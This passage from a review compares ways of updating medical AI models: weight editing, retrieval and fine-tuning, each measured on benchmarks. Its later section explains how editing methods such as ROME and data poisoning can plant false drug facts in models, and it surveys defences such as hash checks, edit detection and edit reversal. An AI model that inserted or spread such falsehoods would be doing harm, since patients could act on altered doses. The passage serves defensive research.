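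LoRA did worst after many edits. In the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-Vision, it preserved 81% of right answers about the same scan or disease after one edit, 68% after 50, 46% after 100 and 7% after 200. BalancEdit preserved 76%, 67%, 60% and 55% after the same numbers of edits. For single edits, LoRA had a better overall score than BalancEdit in all four medical models. A hospital might therefore reasonably prefer LoRA for a few dozen corrections, but not for hundreds.

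Two examples from the 34-billion-parameter model show how BalancEdit's failures could affect a patient. After one edit taught the model to recognise a brain lesion, the model failed on an image with one additional lesion. Another edit corrected a missed consolidation, an area where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces. The model then reported consolidation on a healthy scan of the same patient taken three months later, which it had read correctly before the edit.

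Brain oedema accounts for 660 of the 1,000 edits in the test of combined findings, so the test is narrower than it sounds. The 324 pairs of earlier and later scans cover 43 diseases.

### Crowded representations

Zhu and colleagues trace these failures to how the models represent medical images and questions. They took 4,000 image–text pairs and recorded an embedding for each, meaning the list of numbers that represents the pair inside the model. After scaling every embedding xᵢ to length 1, they calculated

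R = ‖(1/N) Σ xᵢ‖,

the length of the average embedding. R is 1 if all N embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are spread evenly. It was around 0.9, and the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was about 0.8. The embeddings therefore occupy a narrow cone, even though they come from different parts of the body.

When embeddings are this close together, an edit to one finding can easily affect others, as in the earlier example of two similar drugs. The comparison is loose, because these embeddings aren't the keys that ROME edits. Some of the similarity may also come from a component that all the embeddings share, and the findings could still be easy to tell apart in the remaining directions.

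Two experiments support the explanation more directly. Zhu and colleagues edited HuatuoGPT-Vision's answers about the brain and lungs and measured how far the average embedding for each topic moved. LoRA also shifted the averages for the heart and abdomen, while BalancEdit shifted almost only those for the edited topics. They then edited four chest findings using scans that showed one finding each. LoRA brought the embeddings of scans with one finding closer to those of scans with several, which helps a correction carry over between them, whereas BalancEdit often pushed the two groups apart.

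Like GRACE, BalancEdit applies a correction only within a radius of the stored case:

radius = (1 − α)d₊ + αd₋.

Here d₊ is the distance from the stored case to a reworded question about the same image, d₋ is the distance to the original question with a black image, and α is a setting. A scan that shows the edited finding alongside others may fall outside the radius. Widening the radius causes another problem, because BalancEdit merges corrections whose radii cover each other. After 200 edits, it kept 131 separate edited layers and had an efficacy of 93% at α = 0.01, but kept only one layer and had an efficacy of 46.5% at α = 0.5. The best α also varied between models, from 0.05 to 0.2.

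Medical training seems to narrow the cone. R was 0.839 for the general model Gemma and 0.890 for its medical version, MedGemma, and it rose similarly from LLaVA to LLaVA-Med. This may be why BalancEdit and LoRA generally did better on the two general models in M3Bench, although those models also differ from the medical ones in other ways.

### Editing the part that sees

Zhu and colleagues tested a hybrid method that stores a LoRA adapter for each correction and switches it on in the way BalancEdit does. Its best overall score in HuatuoGPT-Vision was 49%, compared with 39% for BalancEdit and 30% for LoRA, and came from editing the projector and the late language layers. Including the vision encoder in the edit brought no consistent gain, even though many errors may begin with misreading the image. One corrected answer may contain too little information to train the encoder to detect the relevant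 features.

*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) edits image classifiers, which have no language model and only assign an image to a category. The method adapts AlphaEdit's protection of chosen facts to images. On a set of skin images, it fixed 92 of 93 errors and lowered accuracy on other images by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 4.0 for fine-tuning. On one liver fibrosis task, both methods fixed all eight errors, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points with X-Edit and 56.7 with fine-tuning. Editing can therefore correct the visual part of a model with limited damage. However, the study tested the fixes only on the edited images, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers learned to recognise the same condition in other patients.

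### Where the benchmarks agree and differ

| | MedMKEB | MultiMedBench | M3Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the edits change | Right answers, to wrong ones | Answers to questions another model got wrong | The model's own errors |
| Other images of the same finding | Yes | No | Yes |
| Same question with an unrelated scan | No | No | Yes |
| Other questions for locality | Medical text and images | Trivia and everyday photographs | Questions about the same scan or disease |
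| Follow-on medical facts | Yes | No | No |
| Effect on a patient's later scan | No | No | Yes |

No method did well on every test in any of the three studies. In both *MultiMedBench* and M3Bench, GRACE often failed when someone reworded the question.

The results of *MedMKEB* and M3Bench differ most for MEND. Its efficacy for single edits was at least 97.6% in all three of *MedMKEB*'s medical models, but 18 to 26% in the corresponding models in M3Bench. In M3Bench, models write their own answers, and Zhu and colleagues wrote new evaluation code to avoid the teacher forcing found in existing editing libraries. *MedMKEB* used one such library, EasyEdit. Scoring may explain much of the gap, but the benchmarks also used different edits and training settings.

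None of the three establishes, before editing an error, whether the model misread the image, misnamed the finding or lacked the right medical knowledge. When a correction fails on another patient's scan, the cause could therefore be a weak edit or an image encoder that misses the finding. All three also consist of short questions and answers, so they don't test whether a correction carries over to a full radiology report or the treatment advice based on it.

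They also don't report missed findings and false alarms separately. An edit that makes a model more likely to report pleural effusion could catch more real cases but could also lead to unnecessary tests for healthy people. To measure both effects, a hospital would need to run the model before and after the edit on a set of scans with and without effusions, including some that only appear to show one.

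## Choosing between editing, fine-tuning and retrieving current guidelines

A hospital that wants its model to follow current guidance can edit the outdated facts in the model, fine-tune it on the new guidance, or retrieve the guidance each time someone asks a question. For most changes, retrieval from a small, current set of documents is the best first choice, mainly because staff can see which text the model received and can replace it within minutes. But a model can still misapply a guideline it has been given, and irrelevant passages can make its other answers worse.

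### What each route offers

| | Weight edit | External-memory edit | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of an update | Seconds to minutes per fact | Often under a second, once the system is trained | Hours or days, including writing the examples | As long as it takes to replace a document |
| Traceability | None in the answer itself | To the stored entry | None in the answer itself | To the passage and its date |
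| Reversal | Restore a saved copy of the weights | Delete the entry | Remove the adapter or restore a saved copy | Delete or replace the document |
| Main side effect | Damage to other facts | Corrections that appear in the wrong answers | Loss of older knowledge | Distraction by irrelevant passages |
| Result of a failure | The old answer, or nonsense | The old answer, or another drug's correction | The old answer in unfamiliar cases | The old answer, or a wrong one with a convincing citation |

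Fine-tuning is harder to reverse than the table suggests. Removing an adapter removes everything trained into it, so a hospital that wants to withdraw one of several hundred facts has to train a new adapter without that fact.

Speed also matters after the update. Thede and colleagues found that adding a document to a retrieval index took almost no time, while WISE needed more than 100 seconds per update. Differences in the time taken to answer questions soon outweighed this gap. Most models that could run on vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, took about 2 to 10 seconds to answer a set of test questions. GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE change the model's computation in ways that vLLM doesn't support, and they took roughly 100 to 500 seconds to answer the same questions. Better software could make them as fast, but for now their slowness makes them less suitable for a busy clinic.

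### SEER-Bench: the same updates by several routes

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on one small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. The updates came from the cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. The researchers asked the model whether each current recommendation was correct. When it answered no, they recorded its alternative answer and an explanation of the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro then turned this material into patient cases for training.

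The training cases came in four formats, which would look something like this for paracetamol:

| Format | What the model practises | Paracetamol example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Giving a recommendation and the reason for it | "A healthy adult has taken eight 500 mg tablets today. Can she take two more tonight? Explain." |
| Fill in the blank | Supplying one missing term or number | "A healthy adult can take at most ____ mg in 24 hours." |
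| Multiple select | Choosing every correct option for one patient | One patient, with options that include both 4,000 mg and 6,000 mg |
| Extended matching | Matching several patients to a shared list of options | A healthy adult, an adult who weighs 45 kg and an adult who has already taken 2,000 mg in a cold remedy, all with the same list of possible answers |

In every format, the training answer explains how the current recommendation differs from the one the model preferred. Only extended matching requires matching each recommendation to the right patients among several similar ones.

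The test, SEER-Bench, has 1,992 cases of 16 types of cancer, drawn from the US cancer registry SEER. Each case describes a patient, and the model has to work out one missing part of the cancer's stage: the extent of the tumour, its spread to lymph nodes, its spread to distant organs, or the overall stage. A stricter score also requires the right reasoning, as judged by GPT-5.4. The researchers used HealthBench Professional, a benchmark built from clinicians' real conversations with chatbots, to check whether the updates damaged other medical abilities.

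| Route | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Fine-tuning, multiple select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fine-tuning, fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
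| CARE (retrieval with compressed passages) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| RECIPE (external-memory edit) | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit (weight edit) | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

Fine-tuning with extended matching had the best score in every column. RECIPE came close when only the stage was scored, but in 14.6% of cases it gave the right stage with faulty reasoning, compared with 5.2% for extended matching. AlphaEdit barely improved staging and lowered the model's HealthBench score by almost two thirds. RECIPE lowered it by nearly as much, although it doesn't change the original weights. Mistaken matches may explain this, since in the MedREK tests RECIPE often inserted corrections where none belonged.

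An extended-matching item contains 2.72 cases on average, so the model trained on that format had about 6,882 decisions to learn from, while the others had 2,530. To check whether this explained the result, Huang and colleagues trained models on 6,882 items in each of the other formats. These models had about 2.7 times as much training text as the extended-matching model, but none scored above 63.4% for the stage or 56.2% for stage and reasoning. Extended matching also lost most of its advantage when each item combined unrelated cases, so training on telling similar patients apart seems to help.

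#### Reasons for caution

Huang and colleagues work for Xunfei Healthcare Technology, a healthcare AI company, and the format they recommend, extended matching, ranked first. They didn't invent the format, which medical schools have used for decades, and they have released the benchmark and code for others to check.

The paper's repeat of the experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is a greater concern. All nine of Llama's scores for the correct stage, and all nine for stage and reasoning, are exactly 0.4 points above Qwen's. Separate experiments on two different models would almost never produce this pattern. The paper's significance tests also list a 2.8-point gap between extended matching and multiple select for Llama, but the scores differ by 3.1. A processing error might explain both problems. Until they are resolved, the Llama results can't count as confirmation, and the Qwen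 results need an independent repeat.

SEER-Bench may also measure skill at staging more than knowledge of recent changes to the staging rules. Extended matching raised accuracy by 7.9 points where the rules had changed often, but also by 6.3 points where they had changed less. The registry data end in 2023, before some of the current rules took effect, although physicians checked every case against the latest guidelines.

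Replacing the model is another option. Without any update, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct stage in 67.3% of cases and scored 0.503 on HealthBench Professional. Fine-tuning brought the small model close to Opus on staging, but its HealthBench score was still only about half as high. A hospital that can use a stronger model should test one first, because updating a weak model may take more work and achieve less.

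Whichever option it chooses, the hospital also needs an up-to-date test. Huang and colleagues tried an older set of questions about non-small-cell lung cancer, only 43.8% of which still agreed with current guidelines. Every updated version of Qwen scored lower on it than the original, in part because some current advice counted as wrong under the answer key.

### Why retrieval did harm in SEER-Bench but not in MedKIT

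Retrieval lowered Qwen's HealthBench score from 0.247 to 0.177, yet MedKIT lists zero loss in general abilities for all its retrieval systems. Thede and colleagues entered zero because retrieval doesn't change the weights; they didn't run the general tests with retrieved passages in the input. They did use retrieval when they tested comparisons for other cancers, and those scores changed by less than one point. But those questions were about cancer treatments, just like the abstracts in the collection, so the test couldn't show how retrieval affects answers about other subjects.

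The basic system in SEER-Bench retrieved three passages per question and prompted the model to answer from them. Many clinicians' questions aren't about cancer, so passages from cancer guidelines would often have been irrelevant. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but other evidence supports it.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined each stage of retrieval for 200 questions. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and the 16 passages for each question together covered a third of the facts a good answer needed. With retrieval, factual accuracy fell by up to 6% and completeness by up to 5%. Llama-3.1-8B was over 8% less accurate when it cited irrelevant passages than when it cited relevant ones. Distracting text probably matters most when a model is already uncertain. In *EXCISE* (2026), misleading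 sentences most often changed a medical answer when the model had been uncertain between the right option and the wrong one that the sentence supported.

Kim and colleagues also tested filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the question before the search. Together, these remedies raised Llama's accuracy by 12% and 8.2% on two difficult sets of exam questions, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%. A hospital's system should therefore be able to answer without inserting any passages when none are relevant. The hospital should also test unrelated questions with retrieval switched on, because testing the model alone would miss harm caused by retrieval.

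### ChronoEvo: having the new guideline isn't enough

Even when a search finds the right guideline, the model still has to work out what the new guideline changes. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this step separately in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, using ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations. They started from the guideline histories in TempoMed and sorted the revisions into 12 kinds, including additions, removals, replacements, new doses and changes in who is eligible for a treatment.

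In the main test, each of 14 models received the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged each answer on three criteria. Recognition means the answer reflects the general direction of the change. Clinical correctness means it is consistent with the new recommendation. Full incorporation means it includes every clinically important part of the change, such as the dose, the eligible patients and the strength of the recommendation.

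| Model | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised nearly all the changes but missed part of more than a fifth of them. About 8% of its answers were clinically incorrect. Larger models generally did better, but within each model family the gap between recognising a change and fully incorporating it didn't shrink by a statistically significant amount.

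Some omissions may have come from the task, because the prompt asked for a direct and concise recommendation and Qwen3-4B could write at most 256 tokens. An answer can omit the strength of a recommendation and still be safe, so clinical correctness is the better guide to danger.

#### The clinicians' check

GPT-5 helped build the benchmark and also judged the answers, which could have introduced bias. As a check, two physicians independently reviewed 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts, then settled their disagreements. They found that 79.3% of the answers were clinically correct, 92.3% recognised the change and 52.0% fully incorporated it. GPT-5 was slightly more lenient, rating 57.3% of the same answers as fully incorporating the change.

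The physicians judged 144 answers incomplete, and 61 of those (about 42%) were also clinically incorrect. The sample deliberately included extra cases of some kinds of revision, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The two physicians were an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, so many of the guidelines were probably outside their specialties.

#### Old advice that remains

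Qwen3-4B wrongly kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. The rate was 3.0% for entirely new recommendations, 10.7% for changes in a recommendation's strength or certainty, and about 10% for changes in who is eligible. When part of the old advice still holds, the model has to separate that part from the rest.

Replacements were also difficult. Qwen recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% of removals. Long recommendations were harder to incorporate too, so it may help to break a rewritten guideline into short, separate recommendations before storing it for retrieval.

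Zeng and colleagues then tried a simple remedy. They told Qwen to give the new evidence priority over any conflicting older advice.

| Outcome for Qwen3-4B | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that stresses the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Full incorporation | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| Keeps outdated content | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixes old and new advice | 4.5% | 2.7% |

The prompt made answers somewhat safer with almost no downside, so it is worth using. But the small rise in full incorporation could be due to chance. Telling a model which source to rely on doesn't ensure that its answers will include every condition in that source.

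ChronoEvo doesn't test editing or fine-tuning, so it can't show that either would do better. The right evidence is always in the input, which makes the task easier than ordinary retrieval. But the prompt also contains the old recommendation, which may make the task harder, since a well-kept collection of current guidelines would leave it out.

### Fine-tuning through a provider's interface

Many hospitals use commercial models whose weights they can't download. Some providers will fine-tune a private version of the model on example questions and answers that the customer uploads. The customer controls only a few settings and may not know which training method the provider uses.

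In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested fine-tuning services on models that OpenAI and Google offered at the time. For each model, they chose 50 changes to medical guidelines that it didn't already follow and trained it on a direct question about each one. They then asked it the same questions, along with new ones that applied each change to a patient.

| Model | Trained question | New patient case |
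|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% |

In one case, the age for routine vaccination against the respiratory virus RSV had risen from 60 to 75 for healthy adults. After training, GPT-4o gave the new age when asked for it directly. But when a question described a healthy 72-year-old woman, the model still recommended the vaccine because she was over 60.

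Wu and colleagues mostly used the services' default settings and trained on one direct question per change, so more varied examples might have worked better. The models they tested are also several generations old, so the scores are little evidence of what a current service can do. But the test is easy to repeat. Before relying on such a service, a hospital should train the model on the rule, then ask it about patients to whom the rule does and does not apply.

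### Retrieval in clinical assistants

Doctors already use retrieval-based assistants, but studies from 2026 have found conflicting evidence on whether these give better answers than general models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), expert reviewers rated OpenEvidence, an assistant that searches the medical literature, above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But two of the five criteria, source quality and verifiability, favour a tool designed to cite its sources.

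Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found the opposite. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, on 100 questions from physicians, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Both companies objected (Spichak, 2026). OpenEvidence's cofounder Daniel Nadler alleged data contamination, which usually means that a model saw test questions during training. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce.

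Neither study shows which approach is best, because the products differ in their underlying models, instructions and document collections as well as in retrieval. A fair test would run the same model with and without document search on questions about recently changed guidance.

The evidence is clearer on whether answers can be traced to their sources. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't assess whether the sources supported the answers. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 studies, found errors of interpretation even where the citations were accurate. Citations therefore let doctors check an answer, but doctors still need to check it.

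Retrieval can also favour outdated evidence. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* argues that standard retrieval is likely to lag wherever evidence is changing, for example after a new drug is approved or screening guidelines are revised. It does not measure this lag, but the argument is plausible because a large collection may hold many papers that support an old practice and only a few that reject it. A hospital can reduce the risk by searching a small set of current guidelines first and removing each version when a new one replaces it.

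### Matching the route to the change

A single dose limit is the simplest case. A program can look up the drug named in the question and insert the current text on its maximum dose, which avoids most of the uncertainty of a general search. An edit makes more sense if the model has to work offline or without a document store. It could also serve as a backup to stop the model from giving the 6,000 mg answer when the lookup fails, but it could still damage other answers.

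Withdrawn drugs are harder to handle, because the model may recommend one that nobody has mentioned. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a 2024 European guideline suggested considering sacituzumab govitecan for some patients with advanced urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. The 2025 version dropped that advice after the drug's US approval for this cancer was withdrawn. A patient asking about treatment options wouldn't name the drug, so a search by drug name would miss the warning. MedKIT's keyword search similarly never found the right trial for recommendation requests. The system should therefore link the warning to the disease as well as the drug. A separate program should also check each answer for the drug's name before anyone sees it, and hold back any recommendation for the withdrawn use. It shouldn't block every mention, since the drug may still be suitable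 for other diseases and patients may need advice on stopping it.

When a whole guideline changes, editing its facts one by one may leave the model with a mix of old and new rules. Retrieval keeps the new version together and shows its date. If the model is given the right passage but keeps misapplying it, fine-tuning on groups of similar patient cases is worth trying.

Users without access to a model's weights can't edit them or use memory methods such as GRACE and MedREK, which need access to the model's internal computation. They can still add text to the input, check the output, use the provider's fine-tuning service or switch to another model.

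| Change | Try first | If that fails | Test before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose limit | Exact lookup by drug name, with the current text in the input | An edit with a checked rationale, or a program that adds up doses | Brand names, combination products, light patients and similar drugs |
| A withdrawn drug | A warning linked to both drug and disease, plus a check of every answer | Stop the model from giving treatment advice for that disease until staff fix the problem | Requests for treatment that don't name the drug, and questions about its remaining uses |
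| A rewritten guideline | Retrieval from the new version only, in short sections | Fine-tuning on groups of similar patients, or a stronger model | Patients on both sides of each changed rule, and rules that stayed the same |
| Any change to a model with inaccessible weights | Retrieval that can insert nothing when no passage is relevant | The provider's fine-tuning service, or another model | The same questions again whenever the provider updates the model |

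## False medical facts inserted on purpose

Methods that correct facts in a model can also insert false ones, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the new fact is true. ROME would write a false daily paracetamol limit of 6,000 mg into a model as easily as the correct limit of 4,000 mg. In CounterFact and MedCF, an edit counts as a success when the model states something false, so a high efficacy score also shows how easily someone could insert a false fact on purpose.

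### What the attack studies found

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, tested 1,025 false biomedical statements on models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Each edit changed a single weight matrix, about 1.1% of the model's weights. Afterwards, the models were much more likely to complete a sentence with the false answer, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. The falsehoods also appeared in text the models wrote freely. After one edit, GPT-J wrote in several contexts that nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, treats high blood sugar.

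The edits didn't change perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so a quality check based on it would have missed them. In another test, Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The altered Llama-3-8B answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original. The changed answers weren't necessarily wrong, and some might have changed after any edit.

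Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) at the Mayo Clinic studied BioGPT, an older biomedical model, in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, using 44 questions about breast cancer care. They planted unsuitable terms, such as the wrong drug for pain, through either training examples or edits to the model. They measured success by how often the planted word appeared in an answer, which doesn't show that the answer recommended it. They conclude that standard measures can hardly distinguish altered models from clean ones, but this fits only the models altered through training, because the edited models wrote less coherent text.

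In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used attacks through prompts and training data to change models' general behavior, such as how often they recommend vaccination. An edit instead changes one chosen fact and requires access to the weights. The training attacks were also hard to notice, since GPT-4o's scores on three medical benchmarks mostly changed by only a few points.

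Neither Han and colleagues nor Das and colleagues describe an attack on a medical model in actual use. The closest case Das and colleagues mention is PoisonGPT, a public demonstration of how people might unknowingly download an altered model. Its creators edited GPT-J to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

### Did falsehoods spread further than corrections?

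Han and colleagues concluded that the falsehoods had become part of the models' wider knowledge. In MedKIT, however, true trial results barely affected explanations or treatment advice. Differences between the two tests probably explain much of this contrast.

| | Han and colleagues | MedKIT |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of fact | One property of a drug or disease | Which of two cancer treatments did better |
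| Model size | 6 to 8 billion parameters | 4 or 8 billion parameters |
| Edits in the model | Apparently one at a time | Up to 283, in weekly batches |
| Open questions | About the edited fact | A comparison that names both treatments, or a request for advice that names neither |
| Score | Similarity between the answer and the false statement | An AI judge's rating of whether the answer agrees with the trial result |

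The scoring is probably the most important difference. Text similarity depends heavily on topic and wording, so an answer about nitroprusside and blood sugar will resemble the false statement whether or not the model reasons from it. Even an answer that rejects the claim could score well. The increase in similarity was statistically very strong, which shows that it was consistent but doesn't show that it was large.

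The type of question also matters, because a ROME-style edit is triggered by the name of its subject, and MedKIT's requests for advice leave that name out. This can't explain the poor results on open comparisons. Model size explains little, since the ranges of sizes overlap. The number of edits may matter more, at least for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which did more damage as MedKIT's updates accumulated.

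Inserted falsehoods also transfer poorly when the test measures more than text similarity. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) edited falsehoods into three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With ROME and MEMIT, success was 72 to 99% on direct questions but only 39 to 58% on transfer, which the paper calls portability, up from 22 to 26% before editing. These edits were also less stealthy than the paper suggests, since only 37 to 50% of the answers that should have stayed the same did.

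Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and attention blocks in later layers focus on it so much that the old fact doesn't reach the answer. The later feed-forward blocks still process the original knowledge much as before. A planted falsehood could therefore dominate text that names the drug while leaving the related facts unchanged, which would fit both sets of results.

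False facts may even be harder to insert robustly than true ones. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic documents to implant beliefs in models. The beliefs that contradicted basic facts about the world were fragile, and the models represented them differently from what they had learned in ordinary training.

These studies give no good reason to think that falsehoods spread further than corrections. A fair test would insert matched true and false statements into the same model with the same method, then judge both on the same reasoning questions. A falsehood that doesn't spread can still be dangerous, because a patient might ask for the dose that someone has altered.

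### Checking where the model came from

The first defence is to confirm that a model file is the one its developer released. Han and colleagues propose comparing the downloaded model's hash, a short code computed from the whole file, with that of the official version. With a modern hash function, the chance that changing even a single weight leaves the hash the same is practically zero. A digital signature from the developer makes it harder for someone to replace both the file and its published hash.

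Han and colleagues didn't measure how well such checks work in practice, and they expect a tracking system for medical models to be difficult to run. A matching hash doesn't prove that the model was sound when the developer released it. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either, because fine-tuning, compression and a hospital's own corrections all change the hash.

A hospital should check the original model file before editing it, record every correction, and compute a new hash for the edited model. It should protect stored corrections, retrieval documents and standing instructions in the same way, since someone could alter those instead of the weights.

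If a file fails the check, a trusted copy of the original makes the investigation much easier. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows which tables changed. A single ROME edit would appear as a rank-one change to one table, and restoring that table would remove the edit. But if someone has also fine-tuned the model, differences throughout it may hide a small edit. The subtraction also doesn't show which fact changed, so the hospital would need to ask both copies the same medical questions.

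### Detecting an edit without the original

Without a trusted copy, a hospital has to look for signs of editing in the model itself. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a classifier to recognise edited facts from the model's last hidden state and next-token probabilities, and tested it on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of edited facts the classifier finds with the share of the facts it flags that were in fact edited. On unedited models, the same procedure scored about 46 to 50%.

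| Editing method | F1 on similar facts | F1 after training on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% | 83–91% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% | 70–77% |
| MEND | 54–81% | Not tested |
| MALMEN, which trains a network to make many edits at once | 62–76% | 7–64% |

The classifier needs a list of facts to check and access to the model's hidden states or output probabilities. The tests also assumed that the investigator knew which editing method to look for. *Position* (2025), a paper on the risks of model editing, argues that such requirements limit the classifier's practical value.

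False alarms are another problem when few facts have been edited, because the tests seem to have contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. For ROME edits to GPT-J, one of the better cases, the scores on one dataset imply that the classifier found 90% of edited facts and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. If 10 out of 10,000 facts were edited, it would find 9 of them and raise about 870 false alarms. It could still shorten the list of facts for a pharmacist to check, but it would also flag the hospital's own corrections.

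Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, removed the need for a list of facts by training part of a model to read an edited table and produce the inserted answer. It named that answer correctly for 91 to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model, but for less than 3% of AlphaEdit edits, probably because those leave a weaker trace.

Youssef and colleagues also tried to identify the type of fact, such as a person's native language, from 30 possibilities. They succeeded 65% of the time in GPT-2 XL but only 27% in Llama-3-8B. An investigator who knew both the type of fact and that someone had inserted "6,000 mg" would still have to search for the drug it belonged to.

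### Reversing an edit

Youssef and colleagues also developed a way to reverse edits without the original weights. Any table of weights W is a sum of simple components, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here each σ is the strength of a component, and u and v are lists of numbers that give its direction. An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so much of it tends to lie in the first few components. The method deletes the first k components and keeps the rest. These are the best results for single edits:

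| Editing method | Model | Original answer restored | Inserted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 94% | 1% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 80% | 2% |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 80% | 6% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 26% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 75% | 2% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 6% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 64% | – |

The two percentages often add up to much less than 100% because the model gives a third answer in the other cases. After reversal, a model might therefore give neither the planted dose nor the right one. The best number of components to delete, k, also varied widely. Deleting one component restored 87% of answers in GPT-2 XL but only 5% in Llama-3-8B, while the best result for AlphaEdit edits in Llama-3-8B required deleting 2,162. Someone who doesn't know how the attacker edited the model would have trouble choosing k.

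#### Keeping the good edits

Deleting whole components also removes a hospital's own corrections. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to avoid this by shrinking only the parts of each component that matter most to the unwanted edits. They made 100 edits and then tried to reverse 50 of them. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model's answers matched the original model's on 96% of the facts they tried to restore, and 74% of the other edits survived. Deleting whole components had preserved only 21% of those other edits. For AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B, the method restored 50% of the original answers and preserved 57% of the other edits, so it would leave many false facts and lose many good corrections.

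This method also assumes that someone has already identified the bad edits. Both reversal studies check only whether the next token matches, which is a weak test for a dose because an answer could begin with the right "4" and still be wrong. When Jiang and colleagues forced edited models to begin with the original first token, only 37 to 57% of the following tokens matched, although they argue that the first token largely determines the rest.

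#### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues found that many ROME and MEMIT edits depend on the same small set of weights. They trained a mask that switches off 4.5 to 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the mask made the original answer more probable than the false one for 68 to 82% of edits that weren't used to train it. When they kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the mask might also make a model harder to edit. The mask protects only copies of a model that keep it in place, and they didn't test it against AlphaEdit.

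None of these detection or reversal studies used medical facts or models with more than 8 billion parameters. Reversal also restores the model's original answer, so it would bring back the 6,000 mg error if the original model had made it. A hospital that can download a trusted copy of the model should do that instead of trying to repair a suspect one.

Falsehoods can also reach a model through text that someone secretly adds to a user's question. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) tries to recover the original answer while that text is still in the input. When a hospital controls the system, finding and deleting the text is simpler.

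### Checking answers against a drug database

Checking a model's output can catch an error without showing how it entered the model. A program could extract the drug, the type of fact and the figure from an answer, then check them against a drug database. If the answer gave 6,000 mg as the daily limit for paracetamol, the program would detect the conflict and withhold the answer. A knowledge graph such as PrimeKG could be used to check contraindications in the same way.

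Han and colleagues suggest comparing answers with medical literature or asking another language model to judge them, but they didn't measure how many planted falsehoods either check would catch. A second model that came from the same altered file could share the error.

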